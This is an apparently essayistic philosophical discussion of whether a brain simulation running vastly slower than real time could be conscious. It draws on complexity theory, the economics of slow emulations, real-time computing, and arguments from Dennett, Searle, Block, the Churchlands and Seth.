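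Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory capacity and the connections between chips, not raw processing power, now limit simulations of mammalian brains. Only the capacity limit supports Salom, because a simulation without enough memory can't run at any speed. Slow connections just make processors wait for data, which doesn't matter if the host has unlimited time. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing power. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but has only about 540 times as much memory.

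### Recomputing instead of storing

A programmer who is short of memory can sometimes recalculate data whenever the program needs it instead of storing it. Izhikevich did this in 2005 because, as Carlsmith explains, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses. His program regenerated the anatomy of the simulated brain at every time step, and this took up part of the 50 days that the simulation ran.

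This works if a short rule can produce the anatomy. But a particular woman's synapses also reflect what she has learned, and no short rule is likely to reproduce her memory of her mother's kitchen. In a closed deterministic simulation, though, the starting state and the program determine everything that happens later, so a host could in principle keep the starting state and recalculate any later part of her brain when needed. Computational complexity theory addresses how much memory this could save, and its answer changed substantially in 2025.

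Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that any computation taking t steps on a Turing machine with several tapes can be done with memory proportional to √(t log t). The best earlier bound, from 1975, was t/log t, which is barely less than t. For machines with a single tape, like Salom's, computer scientists had known since 1968 that about √t is enough.

The method first divides the computation into blocks of b steps, arranged so that each head stays within one section of its tape during a block. Computing a block requires only the latest contents of the sections it uses. Those contents each came from an earlier block, which depended on blocks before it. The dependencies therefore form a tree with about t/b levels and the last block at its root.

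The obvious way to evaluate this tree is to keep about b symbols at each level, or t in total, which saves no memory. James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to reuse the same memory at every level, so that the total is roughly b + (t/b) log b. As b grows, the first term rises and the second falls. They balance when b is about √(t log t), which gives the theorem.

For a simulated life of seventy years at 10^15 operations a second, t is about 2.2 × 10^24. If each operation counts as one step and constant factors are ignored, √(t log t) is about 1.3 × 10^13 symbols. That is several hundred times less than the 5 × 10^15 bits a straightforward program would use. The saving shrinks as the life gets longer, because the theorem's bound grows with t while the straightforward program keeps reusing the same memory. After about eight million simulated years, the theorem would offer no advantage.

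The theorem covers only the memory that the machine writes to as it works. The description of the woman's brain at the start is input, which the machine must be able to read at any time, so all 5 × 10^15 bits of it still have to be stored. Williams says he doesn't know how to extend the result to every computer that can jump to any place in its memory, but it does extend, with a small loss, to those whose pattern of reading and writing can be worked out in advance. A program that visits every synapse in a fixed order might qualify, but one whose order depends on which neurons fire probably would not.

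The Cook–Mertz procedure takes time exponential in the length of a block, and here a block is about 10^13 steps long, so the number of steps would have trillions of digits. By comparison, a simulation that takes a thousand years per simulated second is almost as fast as real time. Williams leaves open whether memory can be saved with a smaller increase in time.

It is also unclear whether such a machine would still simulate the woman in the sense that matters. It would never hold a complete state of her brain in its working memory. It would calculate the same blocks of her life repeatedly and out of order, and much of its work would be on polynomials that encode what happens in a block. The proof that she cannot detect the host's speed assumed a host that goes through the states s(0), s(1), s(2) in order, which this machine does not do. A functionalist who cares only about inputs and outputs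 can ignore the difference. One who thinks the computation has to proceed by the right method may conclude that the machine computes what would have happened to her without anything happening to her. The same doubt arises about lookup tables, which save steps by using gigantic amounts of memory.

### What it costs to keep a slow mind

Memory limits how cheaply a slow mind can run, even if it doesn't limit what is possible. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports Robin Hanson's argument that an emulated person running at half the speed needs about half as much computing hardware, but just as much memory to hold her brain. Slowing her down therefore saves money, but very little once memory is the main expense.

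Let M be the cost of holding her memory for one second of host time, C the cost of computing one simulated second, and σ the slowdown factor. Then:

cost per second of host time = M + C/σ

cost per simulated second = σM + C

As σ grows, the cost per second of host time falls towards M but never below it. The cost per simulated second rises without limit, because the owner pays for storage for longer. Storage and computation cost the same when σ = C/M. Slowing her down by another factor of ten from there cuts the bill per second of host time by 45 per cent, but makes each second of her life cost five and a half times as much.

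Hanson expected the slowest emulated people to run at about the speed where these expenses balance. Using AI Impacts' figures for the brain and the prices of the time, he put that speed between 10^-14 and 10^-6 of normal human speed, with a middle estimate of 10^-10. At the middle speed, a simulated second takes about 320 years, and a person running since the Big Bang would have lived for a little over a year. A host that needs a thousand years per simulated second is only about three times slower than this, and Hanson thought someone might choose the middle speed for economic reasons.

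The estimate depends on the prices of memory and computing falling at similar rates, as Grace says they did in the past. If computing gets cheaper faster than memory does, C/M falls and the slowest affordable people run faster than Hanson expected. The growth of supercomputers since 2004 suggests this is happening, although it reflects what engineers built rather than prices.

### Keeping the machine and its data intact

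The host's maintenance work also grows in proportion to the slowdown, even though the simulation takes the same number of steps at any speed. Suppose the host has to copy everything to a new storage medium every ten years. If each simulated second takes a thousand years, the host makes a hundred complete copies for every second of the woman's life. Each copy contains 5 × 10^15 bits, so the host copies 5 × 10^17 bits per simulated second, or 500 for each of the 10^15 operations that simulate her.

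One simulated year at this rate takes about 32 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe. To keep the expected number of uncorrected errors over that time to one or fewer, the host would need an error rate below one per year for every 1.6 × 10^26 bits. Error correction requires storing extra bits, so a slower simulation may need more memory than a faster one of the same person.

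The machine needs power and a location for as long as it runs. If it stays on Earth, it has roughly five billion years before the Sun becomes a red giant, enough time to simulate about 58 days.

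## When the simulation must keep up with the outside world

A closed simulation can take billions of years because nobody outside is waiting for its results. But if the simulated woman controls a robot body or talks to people in the laboratory, the host computer has to produce her responses in time.

Suppose she takes r seconds of simulated time to respond to an event, and her response works only if it comes between a and b seconds after the event. If the event happens outside the simulation, outside clocks measure this window, so with a slowdown factor of σ she succeeds only when

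a ≤ σr ≤ b

If the event is simulated too, the slowdown stretches the window as much as it stretches her response:

σa ≤ σr ≤ σb

The σ cancels, and she succeeds whenever a ≤ r ≤ b, however slow the host is.

### One mind in three settings

With a slowdown factor of 1,000, a quick human reaction of a fifth of a second takes 200 seconds in the outside world. If the woman controls a robot in a real kitchen, a cup that slips off the counter lands before the host has computed a thousandth of a second of her life. The robot would have trouble even standing, since a body that loses its balance hits the floor within a second or two. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) gives a car's electronic brakes as an example of a system that must respond within a maximum delay. If the woman were driving at 50 kilometres an hour, the car would travel 2.8 kilometres before she pressed the pedal.

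To her, the outside world would seem to run a thousand times too fast.

| Outside event | Host time | Time by her clock |
|---|---|---|
| A cup falls 80 centimetres | 0.404 seconds | 0.0004 seconds |
| A visitor makes a remark | 10 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| A day passes | 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| A year passes | 1 year | 8.8 hours |
| A friend grows old | 30 years | 11 days |

Conversation tolerates delay better than driving does. Live speech would reach her as ultrasound, but the host could record each remark and play it back at her speed. If she took ten seconds to answer, the visitor would wait two hours and 47 minutes. Letters would work better. One that took her half an hour to write would be ready in three weeks, which is bearable, but her friends would still age by years during each week she lived.

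In a fully simulated kitchen, the cup takes 404 seconds of host time to fall and her reaction takes 200 seconds, so she can still catch it.

Engineers have made the outside world seem faster to a computer by slowing its operating system's clock. Gupta, Yocum and colleagues did this in *To Infinity and Beyond* to test software on faster networks than they could buy. With the clock running ten times slower, a connection that carried one gigabit per second seemed to carry ten. The processor seemed faster too, but they could compensate by cutting the system's share of it.

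Network delays also seemed ten times shorter, so the engineers made the link's delays ten times longer. They could not stretch some other delays, such as the time a machine at the other end took to reply. If the stretched delays should appear to last R and the unstretched ones really last δ, a system slowed by a factor of σ measures a total delay of R + δ/σ instead of R + δ. With R at 10 milliseconds, δ at 1 millisecond and σ at 10, it measures 10.1 milliseconds instead of 11. A simulated woman could detect a slowdown from a discrepancy like this.

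### Deadlines as part of the task

In real-time computing, an answer can be wrong because it is late, whereas a payroll program that finishes an hour late still prints the right figures. *RTGPU* (2025), a paper on real-time work with graphics processors, defines a deadline as the longest a task may take without harming the system. Engineers call a deadline hard if missing it means total failure. A deadline is firm if a late result is useless but the system can tolerate an occasional miss. It is soft if a late result gradually loses its value, as the woman's replies to her visitor do.

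Ritchie and Klein argue in *Computing in the nick of time* that we can't explain how a real-time computer succeeds at its task without mentioning how long its steps take, because the timing is part of the task. Philosophers often assume that explanations of how computers succeed can leave this out. The paper's main example is the version of Pac-Man for the Atari 2600, a home games console.

Pac-Man eats round dots in the arcade game but rectangles on the Atari. The console had no dedicated video memory, so the program had to supply the picture while the television was drawing it. An American television drew one line every 63.6 microseconds, enough time for about 76 cycles of the Atari's processor. The graphics chip's designers had expected each line of the background to be symmetrical, so they gave the chip room for only half a line at a time. But the dots were part of the background, and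 the two halves of a line no longer matched when Pac-Man had eaten more dots on one side.

The program therefore had to load the pattern for the left half of the line before the television's electron beam began to draw it, then replace it with the pattern for the right half while the beam was crossing the screen. If it made the change too early or too late, part of one pattern would appear on the wrong half of the line. Rectangles were the best the programmers could manage under these constraints.

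Another program could compute exactly the same patterns on the same processor but ruin the game by delivering them at the wrong moment. An explanation that covers only inputs, outputs and the order of steps would not capture this difference or account for the rectangles.

Ritchie and Klein argue that timing is part of the Atari's task, not just a practical constraint like the machine's price. An ugly, expensive adding machine still adds correctly, but an Atari that misses the beam fails at its task. They also distinguish real-time computing from fast computing. The Atari's processor was slow, and the program could fail by being early, so its programmers needed predictable timing. Complexity theory doesn't cover this, since it describes how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem, and steps have no fixed duration. They also deny that Pac-Man is a special case, because internet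 routers and many everyday devices have to coordinate with other systems in time.

A subtler objection changes the task from "compute A" to "compute A and the time T at which to deliver it", which makes T one more piece of abstract data. Ritchie and Klein reply that knowing when an answer is due does not explain how a machine reliably delivers it then. This is a good reply for the Atari, but it leaves open which clock should measure T when the machine and everything it interacts with are parts of one simulation.

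Critics complain that computational theories of the mind leave out time, and some prefer the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a system changes from moment to moment. Defenders of computation have often replied that timing is a matter of hardware. In the last part of their paper, Ritchie and Klein suggest that the brain may be a real-time computer, with deadlines to meet. If so, the importance of timing is a reason to include it in computational theories rather than abandon them.

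Their conclusion depends on that condition and concerns how to explain thought and action. Campero and colleagues extend the argument to consciousness. A functionalist could accept it by including timing in the definition of the right computation, but would then have to say whether time on the host computer or time inside the simulation counts.

### An Atari running 1,200 times too slowly

Ritchie and Klein write that real-time computing is sensitive to "absolute time", not just the order of operations. But 63.6 microseconds matters to the Atari only because the television's beam takes that long to complete each line. As they say, deadlines depend on the other systems a computer works with. If the processor and the television slow down by the same factor, the program still changes the pattern just as the beam reaches the middle of the line.

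A simulation in Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) illustrates this. They tested whether the methods of neuroscience could explain a chip that engineers already understood, the Atari's processor. Their program simulated every transistor in it, along with the console's graphics chip, at 1,000 clock cycles per second of host time. The original ran about 1,200 times faster, at about 1.19 million cycles per second. At the simulation's speed, a television line takes 76 milliseconds and a complete frame about 20 seconds. The program still rendered over 250 frames each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

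Jonas and Kording called the simulator "too slow to play the game for any reasonable duration", and they also had not reconstructed the hardware for a player's input. Connecting the slow processor to a real television would also have failed, because the beam would have drawn about 1,200 lines, or four and a half full frames, in the time the program took to prepare one line.

A program inside a slow simulation must still meet its deadlines in simulated time. If a programmer added too many instructions to the code for one line, the simulated beam would pass the middle before the pattern changed, and the picture would be wrong on any host. The host has no such deadline, because it can work out what the simulated processor does next before it moves the beam.

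The same mismatch occurs when the player's brain is too slow to meet the game's deadlines. According to Ubuntu's manual for Stella, a program that imitates the whole console, users can run games at between a tenth and ten times their original speed. Stella's debugger also lets them advance a game one instruction at a time. At ten times the original speed, the game still runs correctly, but two seconds of game time pass before a player with a reaction time of a fifth of a second can respond.

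### Dennett on fast thinking

The philosopher Dennett (1987) presents speed as essential to intelligence in *Fast Thinking*, a chapter written in reply to John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagines answering Chinese messages by following a program, without understanding any Chinese, and concludes that a program cannot produce real understanding (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Chinese Room Argument*). Dennett thinks the right program can give a machine a mind, provided it runs fast enough to deal with the world.

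Dennett begins with beings in a two-dimensional world. The wires in a flat brain would get in each other's way, which one critic took as proof that no flat being could be intelligent. Dennett answers that signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. This would allow any number of connections, but it would make the brain slow. Dennett considers this a serious handicap, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to protect itself is not intelligent in practice.

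By similar reasoning, Dennett suggests that only living brains may be fast enough to control a human body. A machine might need many processors working at once, and if each neuron computed with its own molecules, electronic chips might never keep up. Dennett calls this speculative, and the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás had told him that the molecules' effects would spread too slowly for a neuron to exploit their speed. He is still willing to bet that anything as clever in real time as the Star Wars robot C-3PO would be controlled by an organic brain. He cites an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, far beyond the parallel computers of 1987. The supercomputer El Capitan now exceeds that rate more than a thousandfold, so the bet depends on whether the molecules inside neurons do much of the brain's computing.

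As Dennett says, none of this requires a minimum speed in host time. If the events that mattered to a creature happened a hundred times more slowly, it could think a hundred times more slowly "without any loss". If that creature were moved to our world, it would be "worse than moronic" because it would think too slowly to keep up with events.

Dennett also compares two machines that run the same program, one a million times slower than the other. Only the fast one can guide a body through the real world, and Dennett thinks this could justify saying that it has a mind and the slow one doesn't. He adds that slowing down the outside world would have the same effect, "if that made sense". It does make sense in a closed simulation, where the programmers supply the world. If the slow machine had a simulated body and surroundings that also ran a million times slower, it could do everything the fast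 one does, so by Dennett's own test it would have a mind.

A slow mind may cope well with some parts of our world. At a slowdown factor of 1,000, the woman needs about five and a half months to do four hours' thinking, which is fast enough to plan next year's garden but far too slow to drive a car.

### Losing competence or losing experience

Intelligence in Dennett's practical sense depends on how well a creature's speed suits its surroundings, but it is harder to believe that experience does. Suppose the woman has a toothache in her simulated kitchen, and engineers replace the view through her window with live video of a real street, where events happen too fast for her to follow. If experience required her to keep up with the world she perceived, her toothache might stop when the view changed, even though nothing had happened to her tooth or to the brain processes that registered it.

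Dennett would probably resist treating experience separately. He thinks the ability to guide a body through life, "seeing, hearing, acting, talking", is the power that matters for having a mind, and he sees no sense in a further mental power that makes no difference to behaviour, inside or outside the head. Searle thinks the important question is whether there is any experience. He says a robot could cope perfectly with the world and still be "a total zombie", with no experience at all. Dennett doesn't try to settle the question of consciousness in his chapter and leaves a full discussion for elsewhere.

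Ordinary cases suggest that competence and experience can each occur without the other. Electronic brakes meet hard deadlines, and hardly anyone thinks they feel anything. A dreamer has experiences while meeting almost no deadlines in the outside world. Dennett himself mentions a suggestion that some people with Parkinson's disease have brains that are normal but terribly slow. He calls the condition crippling, but nobody would infer that these people feel nothing. These cases are weak evidence about very slow hosts, though, because a dreamer's neurons work at biological speed and Parkinson's disease does not slow anyone a thousandfold.

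Some theorists think that a mind needs continual exchange with its surroundings. Campero and colleagues describe an argument by Landgrebe and Smith that consciousness depends on chaotic interactions between brain, body and environment, which digital computers can only approximate. A closed simulation contains exchanges of this general kind, since the simulated woman moves her hand, sees it move and adjusts her grip. If the approximation isn't good enough, a faster host won't improve it, so the objection doesn't concern speed.

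Another thought experiment can separate the effect of missed deadlines from the effect of a slow host. Suppose the woman controls the kitchen robot with a slowdown factor of 1,000. The host simulates her in steps of a thousandth of a simulated second and takes in one picture from the robot's camera at each step, so the pictures are one second apart by the kitchen clock. Engineers record the pictures and any other signals from the robot. They then start a fast host from the same initial state and give it the same signals in the same order, a thousand times faster.

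Since each state depends only on the previous state and the input, both hosts go through the same states. On each, the woman sees a world that moves much too fast, and she fails to catch the cup. The fast host works at the speed of a normal brain, and if computers can be conscious at all, there is little reason to think the world's speed would stop her experiencing it. People who watch a speeded-up film lose track of events without losing consciousness. A critic may still say that only the woman on the fast host has experiences, but can't give missed deadlines as the reason, because both women miss the same ones.

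## Why slow and crude machines seem mindless

A closed simulation doesn't have to keep up with anything outside it, but many people would still find it hard to believe that someone could live inside a machine that takes a thousand years to compute one second of simulated time. Their doubt might be good evidence about slow machines. It might instead come from the habits people use to judge one another, which they have never had to apply to anything so slow.

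### From a supercomputer to a beach

Salom worries about the opposite prejudice, that readers may find it natural for a supercomputer to contain a conscious person because of the hardware's reputation. He thinks the word "supercomputer" is emotionally charged because powerful machines have entered every part of life and given people the impression that computers can do anything. Modern computers, he says, improve on the first ones only in speed and capacity.

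To remove that influence, Salom replaces the supercomputer with the wooden Turing machine on the beach. Its tape is a row of equally spaced marks in the sand, each an X or an O. A wooden head, perhaps driven by the wind, reads the mark beneath it by probing the depth of the sand at a few points. It then flattens the sand, presses in a new mark and moves one step left or right. The marks contain both the program and the state of the simulated world, so the head can be very simple, and some universal machines need only 22 instructions. Salom avoids electrical parts in case they make the machine seem mysterious again.

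The simulated world contains an android named Data, after the Star Trek character, and a door slams on his finger. If the earlier steps of Salom's argument are right, there is a severe pain somewhere on the beach. Salom asks what feels it. The marks seem unlikely to feel anything, and the head is too simple. A determined physicalist will answer that the whole system feels the pain. Salom replies that in classical physics nothing joins the wood and the sand into a whole, apart from the head reading and changing one mark at a time. The same reply applies to a classical brain, whose parts interact only by pushing, pulling and exchanging signals. Salom would accept this, since he wants to show that a purely classical brain couldn't feel anything either.

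Salom's second purpose, which he considers far more important, is to let people follow every step of a computation. On the beach they find only moving sand, whereas they can imagine that computation inside a chip is a special process that somehow produces experience. This prepares for his later argument that copying the marks would produce as much experience as computing them.

The move to the beach takes away speed, electronics, compactness and mystery all at once, so if a reader stops believing in Data's pain, slowness may not be the reason. One way to find out is to restore the speed. If the head went from one move a second to a billion, then by the earlier estimate for a head that sweeps along the whole tape, a tenth of a second of Data's life would still take about 160 years. The head would have to move another 50 billion times faster to keep up with real time. The beach would then be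 a blur, and the patch of sand that serves as a screen would show Data clutching his finger. Many people would probably find it easier to believe in his pain, but Salom's question about what feels it would be just as hard.

### A man following rules

Salom suggests that a warehouse worker could replace the wooden head, drawing the marks with his finger according to a table of instructions. This makes the beach very similar to the Chinese room. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book that identifies the symbols only by their shapes. People outside hand in symbols, and he follows the rules to hand others back. He may have told them, without knowing it, that his favourite colour is blue but that he also likes green a lot. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand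 any Chinese.

Searle concludes that the same is true of a computer running the program. He states the argument in three "axioms": programs are purely formal, meaning they handle symbols by shape alone; minds have contents that mean something; and handling symbols by shape is not enough to give them meaning. The original argument was about understanding, but Searle later extended its conclusion to consciousness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

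The man in Searle's thought experiment, working from a rule book, would take an extremely long time to answer. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, admit to being tempted to call the thought experiment unfair for this reason. They report Searle's reply that speed is "strictly irrelevant", because a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. Searle agrees on this point with the functionalists he is attacking, but the psychologist Steven Pinker does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pinker thinks Searle has slowed the computation to a rate at which people no longer call it understanding. The philosopher Tim Maudlin considered the same problem and concluded that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we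 do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages.

Suppose the rule book in Searle's Chinese room simulates a Chinese speaker's brain, and each second of brain activity takes 10^15 operations. At one operation a second, Searle would run the simulation 10^15 times too slowly. Even if he worked a billion times faster, he would need more than three weeks to simulate two seconds of thought. If he then sped up by another factor of a million, the room could converse at normal speed, and the people outside might be much less inclined to laugh at the idea that it understands them. But Searle still wouldn't understand Chinese, however fast he worked, and his argument relies on that ignorance.

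Critics most often reply that Searle is only one part of a system, like a neuron in a brain, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and still understand nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Ned Block think that his head would then contain two minds. If someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers wouldn't be about Searle. None of these arguments involves speed, and Searle's doesn't need the room to be slow, although slowness may make it seem more absurd.

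### A crowd acting as one mind

Block had published a similar thought experiment in 1978. *The China Brain* reproduces his description, which begins with little men inside a head. One man's only job is to press a certain button and change a card to "M" when the card reads "G" and a certain light goes on. Together the men carry out a machine table, which works like a Turing machine's table of instructions. A real person has the same table, so a functionalist should say that the head has that person's mental states.

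Block then replaces the little men with the billion people of China, who use two-way radios to "realize a human mind for an hour". He is mainly interested in felt qualities such as pain, and he doubts that the population as a whole could be in pain while nobody in it felt any.

This set-up specifies how many people take part and how long they perform, but not how fast they work. A reader who pictures people operating radios will probably picture something slow. Suppose each person takes ten seconds to do what a neuron does in a hundredth of a second. The system then runs 1,000 times slower than a brain, so the hour contains 3.6 seconds of mental life, enough for a short pain. If everyone worked a billion times faster, the same hour would contain about 114 years.

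Most people would probably still doubt that the crowd had a mind of its own. Block's example seems so strange because its parts are people, who have feelings but don't feel this pain, and they would be unaware of it at any speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how Cole turns the example around by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that squirting chemicals at one another produced someone who understood English. They would be wrong, so people in Block's crowd shouldn't trust their impression that the crowd has no mind of its own.

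Others have objected to the size of the crowd. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland put the number of people needed at 10^30,000,000 or more. The number is so large because a machine table needs entries for every state of the whole system, and even a hundred million on-off switches have about that many possible states. No one can picture such a crowd, so it is hard to see why anyone should trust an intuition about it.

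A crowd in which people stand in for nerve cells and their connections would be much smaller. Searle calls his version the Chinese gym. Churchland and Churchland calculate that it would need at least 10^14 people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They think that if someone assembled it faithfully, it would be a "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain", and that we should assume it could think unless we had reason to believe otherwise. Searle grants that such a large system might have mental features that its members lack. But he says this would have nothing to do with computation, because one man could do the same computation alone, step by step.

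### A magnet that gives no light

Churchland and Churchland invented the luminous room to show how Searle's way of arguing can go wrong. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In their thought experiment, a critic takes a bar magnet into a dark room and pumps it up and down. By Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark. The critic concludes that electric and magnetic forces are not enough to make light.

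Maxwell could answer that the magnet is moving too slowly by a factor of 10^15. The room does contain waves of the same kind as light, but they are too long and too weak for human eyes to detect. Churchland and Churchland imagine that people in the 1860s would have laughed at this answer, although it is correct.

If the magnet moves up and down once a second, its waves are 300,000 kilometres long. If it moves a billion times faster, they are 30 centimetres long, like the radio waves mobile phones use, and the room still looks pitch black. The room would begin to glow only if the magnet moved about half a million times faster again. A billionfold increase in speed would leave the critic's mistaken intuition as strong as before. So even if the Chinese room or the nation of China still seemed mindless when sped up that much, this would be weak evidence that it was mindless.

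The comparison doesn't settle whether slow machines are conscious. If experience is like electromagnetic waves in general, a slow machine may have it without anyone recognising it. But experience might be more like visible light, in which case whether a machine has it would depend on the speed of the process. Radio waves obey the same equations as light, yet no plant can live on them, and the critic is right that nobody could read in that room.

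Churchland and Churchland don't have to choose between these possibilities, because they only want to show that the critic's intuition is poor evidence. They agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they think this is because it processes information in the wrong way. One of their reasons is that programs of the time took far longer than a brain to recognise objects, even though signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. The Churchlands took this slowness as a sign that the programs were using the wrong method. This reasoning doesn't apply to a slow simulation that copies the brain's own method.

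Searle rejects the comparison with light. He says physicists explain light by physical causes "right down to the ground", while 0s and 1s, considered purely as symbols, have no physical powers and can only cause the next step of a program when a machine runs it. Their meaning isn't fixed either. Someone could interpret the symbols in the Chinese room as moves in a chess game or as predictions about the stock market.

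Searle then argues that the comparison works only if his opponents are talking about the hardware, because a program in the abstract has no physical effects and nothing in common with a moving magnet. But if they are talking about the hardware, they have given up the claim that only the program matters. He accepts that it is logically possible for a computer to give off consciousness the way his own gives off heat, but he considers the idea scientifically out of the question.

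The first half of this dilemma is weak, because a running program is a physical process, not an abstraction. Chalmers makes the point with a parody, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are purely formal, being formal isn't enough to make something crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. Salom's wooden head moves real sand, just as a cook following a recipe mixes real ingredients. A functionalist can say that experience depends on a pattern of physical causes that sand, silicon and neurons can share.

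The second half is more of a problem for slow machines, because if physical causes matter, their timing may matter too. Searle says that anything able to cause a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's, just as an electric engine must match a petrol engine's power output to drive a car as fast. Power is energy per second, so an engine that released the same energy over a thousand years wouldn't move the car at all. Searle wasn't discussing slow computers, and he doesn't show that the brain's powers depend on speed in this way. But his view allows for that possibility, while computational functionalism does not.

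### How speed affects what seems to have a mind

*Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) reports four studies that tested whether people use speed to judge minds.

| Participants | What they judged | How speed varied |
|---|---|---|
| 240 students and pedestrians | 22 familiar things, including animals, plants and a rock | Participants rated how fast each one moves |
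| 63 students | Films of robots, an animation and action figures | Human pace, about 2 to 14 times slower, or 2.5 to 8 times faster |
| 49 students | Films of people walking down a city street | Normal walking pace, about half of it, or about one and a half times as fast |
| 94 students | A cartoon blob eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle | The blob's speed stayed the same, while people in the background moved at a third of their matching speed, at that speed, or 3.3 times faster |

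In the first study, participants attributed less mind to things the more their speed differed from human speed. The average correlation was between -0.44 and -0.63 in each of three groups. Among the animals, brain weight did not predict the ratings. In the second study, participants rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent each figure seemed. Ratings were highest at human pace and lowest for the fastest films. Walkers at normal speed were also rated higher than slow and fast ones, and the slowest were rated lowest.

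In the fourth study, the blob seemed to have more of a mind when it matched the people around it, even though its own movements were identical in every film. The effect was small, accounting for about four per cent of the variation in the ratings, and was at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Morewedge and colleagues suggest that people think about minds when doing so is useful. Guessing something's intentions is of little use if it is too fast to escape or so slow that anyone can avoid it. People may also see minds more readily in things that resemble themselves.

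In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) found that people attribute more good qualities and fewer bad ones to those who move at average speed. The earlier results may therefore reflect only a general preference for such people. This preference could explain much of the walking study's results, since three of its four questions were about competence, intelligence and smartness. It less obviously explains the results from the robot films, where participants rated consciousness directly.

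We can learn little from either paper about a machine running 32 billion times too slowly, since the slowest films were only about 14 times slower than human pace. The studies also concern movement that people can see, so they don't explain why supercomputers impress anyone. The second study's results imply that something visibly acting far faster than a human should seem less conscious. But nobody sees a processor's operations, and its output often reaches people at a comfortable pace. The prejudice that Salom describes probably has more to do with reputation than with visible speed.

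The studies suggest a way to test intuitions about the beach. Morewedge and colleagues point out that plants in a time-lapse film can seem to want sunlight. Suppose someone photographed Salom's sand screen each time the program redrew it, then showed the pictures at ten per second. At a thousand years per picture, a one-minute film would take 600,000 years to make. The audience would see Data walk through a door and cry out at normal speed, and would probably find him more convincing than a visitor to the beach would. Both would have observed the same machine, so if the audience decided that it had a mind and the visitor decided that it hadn't, one of them would be wrong.

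Besides speed, the beach lacks other cues that suggest a mind, such as unpredictability. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) gives the example of a car, which seems mindless while it responds predictably but may seem to have a mind of its own when it lurches or stalls. Every move of the wooden head is predictable to anyone who knows its instructions, and this would still be true if it ran faster, though harder to see.

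### How much the intuition is worth

A bias can explain an intuition without showing that the intuition is false. People may think a rock has no mind partly because it doesn't move, and they are surely right. But if people would consider a very slow machine mindless whether or not it was conscious, their reaction isn't evidence about whether it is, so discovering the bias weakens the case against slow minds without strengthening the case for them.

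If someone believes a supercomputer is conscious because it performs a billion billion operations a second, but wouldn't believe the same program was conscious on a slow, crude machine, then computational functionalism isn't what convinced them.

The intuition against crude parts is also weak because it counts against brains too. Gottfried Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine to the size of a mill so that a visitor could walk inside. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor to an enlarged brain would at best see squirts of neurotransmitters. Brains do produce experience, so failing to find experience among a machine's parts is poor evidence that the machine has none. Salom avoids this problem by denying that brains are purely classical machines, but that is not an argument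 against slow machines in particular.

Salom and the functionalist agree that if the supercomputer's simulation is conscious, the one in the sand is too. Salom denies that either is conscious, because he is more confident that wood and sand can't feel pain than that the right computation is enough for consciousness. The functionalist is more confident of the second claim, and so accepts that both are conscious. The research on timescale bias slightly favours the functionalist, because it gives Salom's readers a reason to be less sure of their reaction to the machine in the sand. Anyone who thinks only the supercomputer's simulation is conscious has to name a physical difference between the machines and show that it matters to consciousness for some reason other than making one of them look more like us.

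## Theories of consciousness on which physical timing matters

On several theories of consciousness, brains differ physically from computers in ways that matter for experience, and some of these differences involve time. Nearly all the theories that give physical time a role imply that no digital computer can host experience, so speeding up a slow simulation wouldn't make it conscious. The exception is a revised functionalism on which a computation has to run at the right pace to count as the right computation.

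### Seth's argument from time

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, points out that a machine would be carrying out the same computation whether a microsecond or a million years passed between two steps of its algorithm. Salom takes the same fact to mean that a computed mind could run as slowly as you like, but Seth concludes that computation leaves out something a brain has.

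Seth argues that brain activity belongs to continuous physical time in a way that algorithms do not, because brains consist of living cells. By the second law of thermodynamics, anything left to itself drifts towards disorder, so a cell has to keep repairing itself and replacing its parts. A cell that stops for long dies, so it can't wait a million years between two steps.

Seth connects staying alive with experience through the theory that brains constantly predict the causes of the signals they receive. Some of these signals come from inside the body, and predicting them helps the brain keep heart rate and blood oxygen within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions and moods are predictions of this kind, which would explain why they feel good or bad. The work of staying alive also goes on inside each neuron. He cites the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some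 neurons apparently fire to clear waste products of their metabolism. The timing of such a neuron's firing depends partly on its own upkeep, so nobody can neatly separate its signaling from that upkeep.

Seth also argues from what experience is like. He says it flows rather than jumping from one state to another, so a mere sequence of states leaves something out.

These arguments apply to a simulated woman whether her host computer is fast or slow. Even if a program matched a living brain to the millisecond, that timing would depend on the machine running it. In a longer academic paper, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth lists precise timing among the things brains do that may go beyond ordinary computation, because in a Turing machine "only order, not dynamics as such" matters. He also argues that simulating something doesn't usually produce it. Simulating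 rain doesn't make anything wet, and a simulated brain is guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness.

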